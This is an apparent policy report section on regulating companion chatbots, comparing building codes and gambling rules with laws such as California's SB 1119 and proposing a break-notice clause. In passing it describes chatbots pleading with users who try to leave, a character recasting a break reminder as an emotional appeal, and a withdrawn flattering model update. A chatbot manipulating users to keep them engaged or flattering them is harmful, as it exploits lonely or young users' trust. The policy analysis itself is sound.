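Legislatures can mix the forms. California's SB 1119, as GovBuddy reproduces it, turns off push notifications for children by default, and only a parent can change the setting. It bans dark patterns in the controls it requires and obliges operators to take reasonable measures against chatbots that discourage breaks. Operators must also test their interfaces on samples of children and parents by January 1, 2028, and every two years thereafter, to make sure people can find and use the safety features. This testing requirement comes close to a performance rule, but the statute sets no pass mark, so an operator and a prosecutor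 may disagree about how many children must be able to find and use the features.

*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) proposes a broad rule that would apply only to design features that are persuasive, aim mainly at engagement and create a risk of overuse or compulsive habits. Companies that use such features would have to offer controls and protective defaults, and make the defaults hard enough to change that users don't do so casually. Bans would be for extreme cases. Busch and colleagues warn that overly intrusive rules could lead vulnerable users to circumvent them or move to less safe, unregulated services. The warning is reasonable, though Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok gave the project support or input, and several of them would have to follow such a rule.

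### Florida's wind code

Building codes have required minimum features in private products for decades, and economists have measured what some of them achieved. In Florida, Miami-Dade County adopted the South Florida Building Code at the end of 1957, after a series of hurricanes. In 1974 the state required every local government to adopt and enforce a minimum code, according to FLASH's *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017), a commentary from a disaster-safety nonprofit. Florida therefore already had minimum legal standards when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes and put 11 insurers out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource, and it exposed decades of poor construction.

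In 1996, a state commission began work on Florida's building regulation, which the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* describes as fragmented across 67 counties and more than 400 municipalities. This work led to the 2001 Florida Building Code, a single statewide standard that required stronger roof connections and thicker roof decking.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments to compare homes built before and after the code took effect. It found that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. Each dollar of added construction cost saved $6 in losses, and the added cost paid for itself in about eight years. But homes built after the code also tend to have newer roofs, so such a comparison has to separate the effect of the code from the effect of age.

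A newer study by Wolf, Takeuchi and colleagues handles that problem better. They looked for blue tarps covering damaged roofs in aerial images taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017, and compared homes finished just before and just after the code took effect. Their data covered more than one million homes in eight counties. Homes under the new code were about 22% less likely to suffer wind damage, and the damage was about 27% less severe when it occurred, according to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026). Together, these reductions lower expected damage by about 43% (0.78 × 0.73 = 0.57), at an average cost of about $4,930 per home.

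That is well below 72%, but the code was still reducing damage after sixteen years. The two studies measure different things, and "up to" marks the top of a range. The code also applied to older homes when their owners replaced the roof, so by 2017 many of the "old" houses may have had new-code roofs, which would shrink the measured gap.

### Mandated and voluntary protection against wildfire

Florida's figures cannot show how many owners would have strengthened their homes without being required to. The best evidence on that question comes from California's wildfire codes. After the Oakland firestorm of 1991 killed 25 people, the state began to require fire-resistant roofs in designated hazard areas. In 2008 it added Chapter 7A of the building code, which also covers walls, vents, windows and decks. Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington had no statewide wildfire code in these years, but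 public agencies and nonprofits there ran many programs urging owners to protect their homes voluntarily.

Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records of 55,408 single-family homes that lay inside 112 wildfires in the five states between 2003 and 2020; the fires destroyed 39% of the homes. They compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so that wind, terrain and firefighting were nearly equal. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points (40%) less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. The improvement began with homes built after the code changes. In places without a code, newer homes did little better than older ones, so general progress in construction cannot explain the difference. The published version, Baylis and Boomhower (2026), also finds large effects.

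The codes also protected people next door, because a house that does not ignite does not spread fire to nearby homes. A home's risk of destruction fell by about 2.5 percentage points when a neighbor less than ten meters away had built to the code. This effect disappeared at 30 to 40 meters, about where fire scientists would expect.

Baylis and Boomhower then ask when the requirement is worth its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a damaging wildfire, *t* the reduction in a home's own risk during a fire, *s* the reduction for each of *n* close neighbors, and *L* the loss when a home burns down. The yearly benefit of protecting one home is:

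- *p* × (*t* + *ns*) × *L*

They estimate *t* at 0.195, *s* at 0.034 and *L* at about $978,000. For a home with no close neighbors and a yearly fire risk of 0.45%, the benefit is about $860 a year. Over 40 years, at a 5% discount rate, that is worth roughly $15,000, close to their $15,660 estimate of the compliance cost. A home with four close neighbors breaks even at a yearly risk of only 0.27%. Fully retrofitting an existing home costs $62,760, which pays off only in a few places where the fire risk is extreme.

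Their comparison of a mandate with voluntary action also accounts for the share *μ* of owners who would protect their homes without a law. The mandate's net gain is (1 − *μ*) times the net gain from protecting everyone. They estimate *μ* at about one third from limited inspection data, so about two thirds of the gain depends on the law. The same factor applies to losses, so mandating a feature that is not worth having does more damage when fewer companies would have adopted it anyway. For chatbots, a mandate would therefore have the largest effect, good or bad, if it covered the low-supply features in the previous section's table.

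The benefit to neighbors has no obvious counterpart for chatbots. The closest may be any company that other people gained when participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI assistants, but the trial did not measure this.

### Evidence from the 2025 Los Angeles fires

The Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 tested building codes in dense suburbs. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, analyzed 9,883 residential buildings that inspectors visited after the Palisades fire, which had destroyed 5,566 of them. Each standard deviation increase in construction year was associated with 15% lower odds of destruction, other things equal. But each standard deviation increase in the number of buildings within 100 meters was associated with about four times the odds. A code that governs individual houses doesn't change the distance between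 existing ones. The study is observational, and much of the pattern of loss remained unexplained, including the movement of the fire.

The fires also showed that one weak part can let fire into an otherwise resistant house. *Lessons from the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (UC ANR Fire Network, 2026) reports that most walls in the two areas were stucco, which resists fire fairly well, so windows became the weak point. Heat from burning buildings next door broke the panes and let the fire in. In December 2025, the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, which insurers support, reported that homes with four protective features had a 54% chance of escaping damage, compared with 36% for homes with only one (IBHS, 2025). Neither figure isolates the effect of construction, and UC ANR Fire Network attributes most home survival in the Eaton fire to people putting out flames. Travis Longcore of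 UCLA told the Los Angeles Times that the institute's related findings on vegetation near houses were exploratory, because its team had not checked whether the age of the homes was influencing them.

Chatbot features probably depend on each other in a similar way. A break reminder will do little if the character then asks the user to stay, and an exit button will do little if the app sends a notification ten minutes later to bring the user back. This favors writing the requirements as a set.

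Even a good rule protects only the people its definitions cover. Thousands of people in Altadena, where the Eaton fire burned, did not have to rebuild with fire-resistant materials. Chapter 7A applies only in zones that the state has mapped as hazardous, LAist reported, and their streets lay outside those zones.

### Energy codes and disappointing savings

Energy codes are a closer parallel to chatbot rules than wind or fire codes, because their results depend on how people behave once the feature is in place. Florida tightened its energy code shortly after 2000. *Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?* (Jacobsen and Kotchen, 2010) compared utility bills for Gainesville homes built just before and just after the change. The newer homes used 4% less electricity and 6% less natural gas. The average household recovered the extra cost in 6.4 years, or in 3.5 to 5.3 years counting the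 avoided air pollution.

California had promised far more. In 1979 its energy commission predicted that new building codes would cut energy use in typical buildings by at least 80%, a forecast that opens Levinson's working paper *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*. The published version, Levinson (2016), in *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?*, tested the savings in three ways:

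- by comparing similar households in older and newer houses
- by examining how energy use rose on hot and cold days
- by setting the difference between old and new houses in California against the same difference in other states

All three fell well short of the projections. *Have green building codes succeeded in saving energy?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that California homes built after 1990 used 10–15% less electricity and 25% less gas than comparable homes built before the codes, but that newer homes in states with much laxer codes had improved about as much.

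One possible reason is the rebound effect. People in a drafty house may use only a fan on a warm afternoon, while people in a well-insulated one turn on the air conditioning because it is cheap to run and works well. They are more comfortable but save less energy than the engineers expected.

A later study gives the 1978 code partial support. *Residential building codes do save energy* uses hourly electricity readings from 158,112 California houses in 2012 and 2013. Houses built in 1980–82 used 13% less electricity for cooling than houses built in 1975–77, close to the engineering projections for cooling made when the code was new. The two results can both be right, because Levinson looked at total use across decades of codes, while the later study looked only at cooling in houses built shortly before and after the 1978 code.

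This is a warning against promising too much for a chatbot law. A one-hour limit may well shorten sessions on the product it covers, but its effect on loneliness depends on what users do with the time, and some will open another app. If a legislature justifies a break rule by forecasting a large fall in loneliness, it may have to defend the rule when the forecast proves wrong, even if the rule worked as written.

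### The institutions that make codes work

A building code consists of institutions as well as text. The table lists the main institutions and the nearest equivalent of each in the companion chatbot laws.

| Institution | In buildings | Nearest chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Experts publish a common text and revise it every three years; states and cities adopt it, often with changes | Little so far; state definitions and numbers differ |
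| Permit | A builder submits plans and waits for approval | SB 1119's risk assessment before release, which the operator writes and no agency has to approve |
| Inspection before occupancy | An inspector checks the work before anyone moves in | Independent audits, which California will phase in for large operators |
| Product testing | Laboratories rate roofing and other components | SB 1119 makes operators cite the public benchmarks they consulted, but prescribes no test |
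| Insurers' ratings | Insurers' data services grade how well communities enforce their codes | None in SB 1119 |

Product testing may be the most useful of these to copy. To earn a Class A rating, a roofing material must withstand a burning piece of wood, one foot square, in a strong wind for 90 minutes without igniting. The test measures whether one part of the house does its job under a fixed stress, because no laboratory could establish whether the whole house will survive a wildfire. Chapter 7A mixes such tests with plain specifications. Windows must resist fire for 20 minutes, but a vent needs only a fine wire mesh.

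A regulator could similarly test how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave. A tester would say goodbye 500 times, in varied words and after both short and long conversations, and count the replies in which the chatbot pleads, asks a new question or changes the subject. The rule would cap the share of such replies. Nobody would have to prove that a particular user was dependent, and the company could choose how to meet the limit. A performance rule like this avoids most of the vagueness of a ban on "discouraging" users from leaving, although someone still has to define what counts as pleading.

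Building codes reduce losses more when they are well enforced. The International Code Council credits proper administration of Florida's code with a further 15–25% reduction in losses, but it writes and sells model codes, so it has an interest in this finding. In a 2019 article for Wharton, the Florida researchers reported a similar conclusion from insurers' loss data and enforcement grades. Insurers can also reward owners directly. According to IBHS's *Understanding Building Codes*, a house that meets one of the institute's voluntary standards receives a certificate that the owner can give to the insurer. Similarly, a company that insures chatbot operators against lawsuits could ask for the results of an exit test.

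Scheduled revision lets a code become stricter or looser as the evidence changes. When the International Code Council updated its wind criteria for 2012, the new codes generally lowered the design wind speeds along much of the East and Gulf Coasts, as Moghim and Ramanathan (2017) note. SB 1119 sets its session and daily time limits in the statute with no scheduled revision, so changing them takes another bill. A legislature could instead fix the goal in law, let an agency set the numbers and require it to review them every two or three years. However, each review would give a company that failed to stop the bill another chance to fight the limits.

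### Where the analogy is weak

A wall changes little after inspection, but an AI product can change within days, as when OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within a week. According to a critical essay from the Hoover Institution, updating building codes and their enforcement takes three to ten years, longer than most chatbot models stay in use. During an A/B test, different users get different versions, so an inspector may never see the one that causes trouble.

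SB 1119 handles this by attaching duties to each "substantial modification," meaning an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The definition should cover a personality change like the April 2025 update, but an operator could argue that a warmer tone changes neither. A drafter could remove the doubt by tying the duties to a test instead. Every update released to the public would have to pass the exit script again, and a computer can run most of that script overnight.

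Buildings also change over time. After the collapse of the Champlain Towers South condominium in Florida, Miami-Dade County strengthened its program for reinspecting older buildings, the International Code Council reports. In one respect, software is easier to regulate than housing. A California retrofit costs about four times as much as building to code in the first place, so old houses stay dangerous for decades, but an app update can give every user an exit button within days.

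The difference in what researchers can observe is harder to overcome. A burned house is easy to see, and almost everyone agrees that it is a loss. Dependence on a chatbot develops slowly and mostly in private, and some heavy users value the hours they spend. The building studies could also compare older houses with newer ones on the same street. If a chatbot law takes effect for everyone on one day, researchers will have no chatbots still operating under the old rules for comparison. The strong results for wind and fire codes show that mandatory features can work where engineers understand the cause of the harm, but they are not evidence that breaks or exit rules will reduce dependence.

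A building code regulates materials, while some companion rules regulate what a chatbot tells people. An exit button is arguably as much a physical feature as a fire door. But a ban on pleading restricts words, and New York's ban on flattery restricts almost nothing else, so American operators will probably invoke the First Amendment against both. Drafters have good reason to use a button, a setting or a notification schedule where it achieves most of the goal, and to regulate wording only for the rest.

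### Costs and entrenched incumbents

Builders have long objected that codes make houses more expensive. When Florida's statewide code took effect, ACHR News' *Florida Building Code Could Increase Installation Costs, But Reduce Energy* cited reports that it could add 12% to the price of a new home in some areas. Years later, BRINK News' *Building for Disaster* described continuing efforts to weaken the code because of construction costs.

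The objection has some merit, since buyers do pay for thicker roofs, but cost estimates vary widely. For wildfire codes, Baylis and Boomhower cite home builders' association estimates of $7,868 to $29,429 per house, while in one independent estimate the net cost was zero because the fire-resistant siding was cheaper than the usual kind. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Safety and Insurability Briefing* (2026) puts the extra cost for a $500,000 house in Altadena at about $13,000, or 2–3%.

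Unlike a better roof, which uses more material, a chatbot session that ends when the user wants it to saves computing power. The company mainly loses the revenue from the extra minutes. If the user would rather have left, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the rule is meant to eliminate those minutes. If a clumsy limit cuts off a conversation the user valued, a legislature should count the user's loss. Exit rules have another advantage over forced breaks here, because they take nothing from a person who wants to continue.

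Entrenchment is the more serious worry. Suppose an annual audit costs $200,000 (an invented figure). A startup with 50,000 users pays $4 per user, while a company with 50 million pays less than half a cent. A specification can also lock in the kinds of products that exist when the legislature writes it. The button rule, for example, would not suit a voice companion. Large companies also have the staff to help write the standard, so they can steer it toward what they already do.

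Building officials deal with the second problem by accepting alternative methods that perform as well as the specified one. A chatbot law could do the same by letting an operator skip the button if its product passes the exit test. SB 1119 reduces fixed costs by letting an operator cover a group of comparable chatbots with one risk assessment. It also exempts operators from audits until 2032 if their yearly revenue is less than $500 million.

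That exemption covers the small companion apps whose operators are least likely to show restraint, but it exempts them only from the audits. A small operator that admits children must still provide the protective features. These cost far less than an audit, and a regulator can check many of them by downloading the app.

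## Writing a rule on breaks, with the record of gambling regulation

New York, California and China have each required operators to show users a timed notice during long chats. The rules differ in who sees the notice, how often it appears, and what it says. A drafter has to settle those points, as well as when the clock starts, what ends a session, whether the user can dismiss the notice, and whether the chat then stops.

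### The existing rules compared

| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 | China, Interim Measures | California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | All users | Known minors | All users of covered services | Children |
| Interval | At the start, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use | None stated for reminders; sessions stop at one hour by default |
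| Message | The chatbot is not human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Watch how long you have been using this | A usage reminder; separately, a periodic notice that this is AI |
| Does use stop? | No | No | No | Yes, unless a parent changes the setting |

Operators of AI companions in New York may give the required notice in speech or in writing, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Someone who has chatted from nine in the evening until midnight hears or reads only that the chatbot is a computer program, which she very likely knew already.

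SB 243 is closer to a true break reminder. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), a bill to amend it that stalled in August 2026, retains its wording. Operators must provide the notice "by default," which implies that someone may switch it off, but the clause does not specify who, so a 14-year-old could presumably do it in the settings menu.

Article 18 of the Chinese rule requires two reminders. An operator that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that AI generated the content. An operator must also remind users to watch their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. The condition about dependence applies only to the first reminder, although Latham & Watkins applies it to both. 财闻's *人工智能拟人化互动服务新规今起施行 划定多重安全底线* (2026), which relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, gives Chinese wording that supports this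 reading. So does a Japanese law firm's full translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The two-hour notice therefore applies to every user of a covered service, including adults who show no sign of dependence. This also makes it easier to inspect, because nobody has to decide first whether a user was dependent.

SB 1119 likely leaves a six-month gap in California's break rules, which one more sentence postponing the deletion of SB 243's notice to July 1, 2027 would have closed. The new law also drops SB 243's fixed interval. The chaptered text on GovBuddy requires "usage reminders" and a notice that the child is talking to AI, repeated periodically during long interactions, but sets no interval for either. This hardly matters under the default one-hour limit, but if a parent raises the limit to four hours, the law doesn't fix how often the child must see a reminder. The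 law also doesn't set how long a child must wait after the hour is up. One operator might let the child start a new session a second later, which would turn the limit into a reminder, while another might require an hour's wait.

### Starting and stopping the clock

None of these rules defines how long a pause must be to end a session. Suppose a user chats from 8:00 to 9:40, takes a ten-minute shower, and chats again from 9:50 to 11:30. If any pause over five minutes ends a session, she has had two sessions of 100 minutes and never sees a two-hour notice. If only a pause over thirty minutes ends one, she has had one session with 200 minutes of chat, and the notice is due at 10:10. An operator that prefers fewer notices will choose the five-minute definition.

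A long pause rule creates the opposite problem with slow text conversations. Someone who sends a message every twenty minutes between nine and five never pauses for thirty minutes, so a clock that runs continuously would show eight hours. A better clock counts active time. It could add up the gaps between messages, counting each as at most two minutes, which gives this user 48 minutes over the day. The cap will undercount the time of people who write long messages or think before they reply, and a drafter concerned about this can raise it. Voice products need a different measure, such as the time during which either side is speaking, because people leave a connection open while they cook.

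The timer also has to count all of the time spent on an account. If each character has a separate timer, a user can talk to three characters for fifty minutes each without any timer reaching an hour, and an app that suggests a new character at minute 55 will appear to comply. SB 1119's daily limit avoids this problem by covering all the companion chatbots under one operator's control, but its session limit refers only to "a companion chatbot."

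### How much chat time a notice can reach

The choice of interval depends on how long people's sessions last. Operators know session lengths but legislatures mostly do not, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose session lengths are lognormal, a common shape for durations when most are short and a few are very long. If the median is 15 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.2, the mean is 15 × exp(1.2²/2), or about 31 minutes.

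For a notice that appears after *T* minutes, let *z* = ln(*T*/15)/1.2, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. Then:

- share of sessions that reach the notice = 1 − Φ(*z*)
- share of all chat time that falls in those sessions = 1 − Φ(*z* − 1.2)

For a notice at one hour, *z* is 1.16, so 12% of sessions reach the notice, and they contain 52% of all chat time. But much of that time has already passed when the notice appears. The time that remains is the total length of those sessions minus *T* minutes for each one.

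| Notice appears after | Sessions that reach it | Share of chat time in those sessions | Share of chat time still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12% | 52% | 28% |
| Two hours | 4% | 30% | 14% |
| Three hours | 2% | 19% | 8% |

Even if every user stopped chatting as soon as the notice appeared, a three-hour notice would cut total chat time by only 8% in this example. A one-hour notice could cut more than three times as much chat time, but it would interrupt more than six times as many sessions, including many in which nothing is wrong. Users who see a notice every evening will learn to close it without reading it.

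The true figures could be quite different. In the British Gambling Commission's data from around 2024, online slot sessions averaged roughly 17 minutes, and about 6% lasted more than an hour. Companion chats may run longer. Before choosing an interval, a legislature should require large operators to report the distribution of their session lengths. It should also ask how many minutes come from people who open the app a dozen times a day for ten minutes each. Only a daily cap would reach these people, because their sessions are too short to trigger a session notice.

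### Pop-up messages in slot games

Gambling companies have used timed messages for years, and because they record every bet, researchers can see what players do next. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared 400,000 sessions from before an Austrian gambling site began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive slot plays with 400,000 from after. About nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 plays when the site showed the message, but this was still only about 1% of the players who saw it. Only about one session in a hundred lasted long enough to trigger the message.

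*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) then compared two wordings of the message. The original told players only that they had played 1,000 games and asked whether they wanted to continue. The new one added that few people play that many, that the chance of winning does not improve with time, and that a break often helps. With 800,000 sessions in each condition, the share of players who stopped rose from 0.67% to 1.39%. The new wording roughly doubled the message's effect, but nearly 99% of players still kept playing.

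Neither study randomly assigned players to a message, and both measured whether a session ended, not whether the person gambled less that week. A player who stopped at 1,000 plays and returned later that day would therefore count as a success. Vaguer messages may have no effect. Newall and colleagues (2023) gave people money to bet on online roulette and showed some of them the British industry's slogan "Take Time to Think." They found no credible evidence that the slogan changed how people bet.

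If a chatbot notice worked as well as the better slot message, it would end 1.39% of the sessions that reached it. In the invented example, a single notice at three hours would reduce total chat time by about 0.1%, and one at one hour by about 0.4%, assuming nobody made up the time later. Chatbot users might respond more than slot players, who have often just lost money they want to win back, or less if the character is in the middle of a story. But the effect would have to be many times larger for a dismissible notice to change total use noticeably.

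This helps explain why companies accept such notices. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* reported that OpenAI introduced break reminders voluntarily while saying it judged success by return visits, not time spent. A user who takes a break and comes back in the morning does not lower that measure.

### Forced breaks

A forced break should do more than one that users can dismiss. The best evidence comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. Its customers have to identify themselves before they play, so researchers can follow one person from session to session. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling among Norwegian video lottery terminal players* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) studied some 7,000 people whose machines had cut them off after an hour of continuous play. It compared these sessions with similar ones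 that were not interrupted. The break stopped play while it lasted, but the study found no clear reduction in how much people gambled afterward.

The length of the break may matter. Hopfgartner and colleagues (2022) compared breaks of different lengths, up to fifteen minutes, among Norsk Tipping's online customers. After the fifteen-minute break, people stayed away for disproportionately longer than after shorter breaks, so some of them evidently found something else to do. When they came back, they gambled about as intensively as before.

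A break can also make people want to continue. Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Breaks in Play: Do They Achieve Intended Aims?*, randomly assigned 141 university students to play simulated blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Craving was higher after the eight-minute break than with no break. The researchers suggested that a break alone could be counterproductive, and might work better with a message that gave players something to think about.

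The students were playing a simulation in a laboratory and could not leave, whereas Norsk Tipping's customers were free to do something else. This may be why a longer break raised the students' craving but kept the customers away. A forced break probably helps most when someone is playing out of inertia, and least when they are eager to go on and have nothing else to do for ten minutes. Lonely users of companion chatbots are more likely than most people to be eager to continue and have nothing else to do.

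### Limits on money and speed

The gambling rules with stronger evidence behind them mostly do not interrupt play. They reduce how much a player can lose, or how quickly.

Between 2007 and 2009, Norway banned its existing slot machines and then introduced slower ones under the state monopoly, with mandatory limits on losses. *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway* (Rossow and Hansen, 2016) describes a fall in total gambling and in calls to the national helpline after the changes. This is some of the better evidence that regulation reduced harm as well as play. But Norway had no slot machines for a time, so the fall cannot be credited to the loss limits alone.

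In 2016 Norsk Tipping added a limit of 20,000 kroner a month across all its games. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018) followed about 54,000 customers and found that those who received a message when they had used 80% of their own limit went on to bet less than comparable players. Such a message shows customers how much of their limit they have used, which they may not have added up themselves.

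National surveys by the University of Bergen put the share of Norwegian adults with a gambling problem at 0.9% in 2015, 1.4% in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the monthly limit reduced harm, because the answer depends on which later year is compared with 2015. Advertising and payment blocking also changed over the same period, which included the pandemic.

Britain has concentrated on the design of the game. Since October 31, 2021, an online slot spin has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The same rules banned autoplay, which let the game spin repeatedly without a new button press, and required sites to show players how long they had played and how much they had won or lost. In 2025 the government capped stakes at £5 per spin from April 9, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from May 21. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour,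 and so stake at most £7,200 under the £5 limit or £2,880 under the £2 limit. Players win back much of that money, so their losses are far smaller.

The Gambling Commission reported in its 2023 assessment of the 2021 changes that play had become less intense, with no sign of players raising their stakes to compensate. The rules had taken effect on every licensed site on the same day, so there was no comparison group. Less intense sessions do not establish that gambling harmed fewer people. Industry revenue would not show this either, because the same total can come from many small losses or a few ruinous ones. Some gamblers may also have moved to unlicensed sites.

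The table separates three effects that supporters of such rules often run together.

| Measure | Effect on the session | Effect on total play | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up after 1,000 plays | About 1% of players stop | Not measured | Not measured |
| Forced break | Play stops during the break | Little, apart from a longer pause after fifteen-minute breaks | Not measured; craving rose in one experiment |
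| Norwegian machine ban and loss limits | Slower play on the new machines | Fell | Helpline calls fell, but several changes coincided |
| British rules on spin speed and autoplay | Less intense | Uncertain | Uncertain |

### What carries over to conversation

A slot player's expected losses rise with every spin, so a rule that reduces the number of spins also prevents some expected loss. Time spent talking to a chatbot varies much more in value. The third hour may be compulsive, or it may be when someone finally talks about a bereavement, and a break rule treats both alike. This matters less for a notice that the user can dismiss in a second than for a forced break, which could cut someone off in the middle of a disclosure about suicide. Any rule that stops use therefore needs an exception that keeps the crisis referral on the screen and lets the conversation reach a safe end.

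Craving may well carry over from gambling to chatbots, since some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can also message users during a break to ask where they have gone, so a forced break should silence notifications and messages from the character until the user returns.

British regulators got their clearest result by changing the pace of play. A chatbot that keeps sending messages after the user stops replying resembles autoplay, as does a voice companion that fills every silence with a new question. A rule could require the product to wait for the user. Unlike a three-hour notice, it would apply from the first minute, and people who want to keep talking still could. The British evidence doesn't prove that such a rule would reduce dependence, but it suggests that drafters should consider the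 pace of conversation as well as its length.

Norsk Tipping's loss messages suggest that a notice should give users figures about their own use, such as "You have chatted for two hours today and eleven hours this week." People may not know these figures, and an operator can easily calculate them. The Chinese notice comes closest to this because it at least concerns the user's time.

Who delivers the notice matters too. The Chinese rule lets operators remind users in a pop-up or in the dialogue itself, where the character could turn the reminder into an appeal ("They want me to tell you to take a break, but I was so enjoying this"). A pop-up from the app with fixed wording avoids that, but the rest of the product may still encourage users to continue. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, argues in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of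 the People's Daily, that pop-ups and a minors' mode do not by themselves mean that a platform has met its duty. Yao says regulators should also ask whether the platform's design draws users into continued interaction.

### The dispute over "not human" reminders

New York's notice, half of SB 243's notice and one of the two Chinese reminders tell users that they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, object to such reminders in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that many users already know what they are talking to, and confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip. Legislators seem to assume that people become attached because they forget what the chatbot is. For users who haven't forgotten, the reminder adds nothing new and will not loosen the attachment.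 It may also hurt isolated people by telling them that their one source of support is not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think this distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

An experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, gives this argument some support. People described a difficult situation and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The label therefore takes away part of what a lonely user comes for. The study involved only a single exchange, though, so it cannot show how the tenth reminder affects someone who has used a companion for a year.

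Defenders of the reminders can answer that a user who knows the character is software may not keep that in mind late at night. The Times's reporting on ChatGPT describes people who came to hold delusional beliefs over very long conversations. Young children and some elderly people may not have known they were talking to software at all. The danger that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe is also a hypothesis, and they call for research into how and when to remind people, not for an end to disclosure.

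The disagreement depends on which users see the notice most often. Repeating it helps if most of them are confused about what the chatbot is, but does nothing or makes them feel worse if most of them already know and are lonely. Yao's account of children partly supports the second view. Yao suggests that as the interaction goes on, children may care less about whether the other party is a machine and more about whether it responds to them. If so, the notice reminds them of something that matters less to them by then.

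The objection applies most strongly to the Chinese and New York rules, for different reasons. The Chinese rule directs the "this is AI" pop-up at users who already show signs of dependence, while New York's repeats that message to everyone and offers nothing else. Legislatures can avoid most of the problem by separating the AI disclosure from notices about time. Operators would disclose that the chatbot is AI at the start and whenever a user asks, and later notices would be about time. Because confused users would then get fewer reminders that the chatbot is AI, the law could let operators repeat the disclosure when a user's messages suggest they believe the character is a person.

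### Draft text for a break notice

The clause below puts these choices into words. The numbers are illustrations, and an agency could set them after seeing operators' data.

1. An operator shall show a usage notice after every 60 minutes of active time in a session.
2. Active time is the sum of the intervals between messages, counting no interval as more than two minutes. In voice chat, it is the time during which the user or the chatbot is speaking. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The count covers all of the operator's companion chatbots and all devices on the account.
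3. The notice shall state the user's active time in the session and in the past seven days. It shall offer two equally prominent choices, to end the session or to continue.
4. The notice shall come from the application and not from a character. The chatbot shall send nothing until the user chooses, and shall not comment on the notice.
5. An operator shall delay the notice while its crisis protocol is active.

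Under this text an adult can dismiss the notice with one tap, because the gambling studies give little reason to think that forced breaks would reduce adults' total use. A legislature that wants a forced break for children should specify its length, which SB 1119 leaves open. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable starting point, since it was the longest break in the Norsk Tipping comparison and the one that kept people away after it ended. The added clause should also bar the operator from sending the child messages or notifications during the break.

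## Setting time limits and defaults, with the record of games and social media

A user who dismisses every break notice can still chat all day. California's SB 1119 goes further for children by limiting the total. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits users under 18 must start each child's account with four settings, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy:

- a limit of one hour for a single continuous session
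- a limit of two hours a day across all the companion chatbots the operator controls
- push notifications off
- persistent conversational memory off

Only a parent or legal guardian can change them.

### What each setting does

The session limit ends a long sitting, and the daily limit also caps the total time across many short ones. The statute doesn't define a day. If an operator resets the count at midnight, a child can use up one day's allowance between 10 p.m. and midnight and then start on the next. A drafter could prevent this by starting the day at 5 a.m.

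Turning off push notifications stops the app from using the phone's lock screen to prompt the child to return. The provision on this setting does not mention emails or text messages, so an operator might still send those. A separate provision requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, which would cover some of those messages.

Persistent memory means using earlier conversations in later ones. With it off, a child who tells a character about a quarrel with a friend on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday. This setting may change the product more than the other three, because it is hard for a child to sustain a relationship with a companion that keeps nothing from earlier conversations. Operators may still keep information they need to protect the child, identify the user or apply preferences such as educational settings.

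The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their past conversations for them to reopen and continue, provided it does not use the stored text to build a lasting profile. It may also turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening its safety measures. For example, the controls could stop the chatbot from recalling or continuing earlier conversations on topics the operator considers risky. Because the allowance for stored conversations starts at 16, a 13-year-old may be unable to reopen yesterday's chat about a history essay.

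A parent can adjust each setting in either direction, and for a child under 16 the controls must also let the parent block access entirely. If no parent account is linked to the child's, the settings stay locked. A 17-year-old whose parents ignore the operator's emails therefore keeps the two-hour limit until turning 18. The statute's definition of "parent" excludes the parents of an emancipated minor, which apparently leaves nobody who can change that minor's settings.

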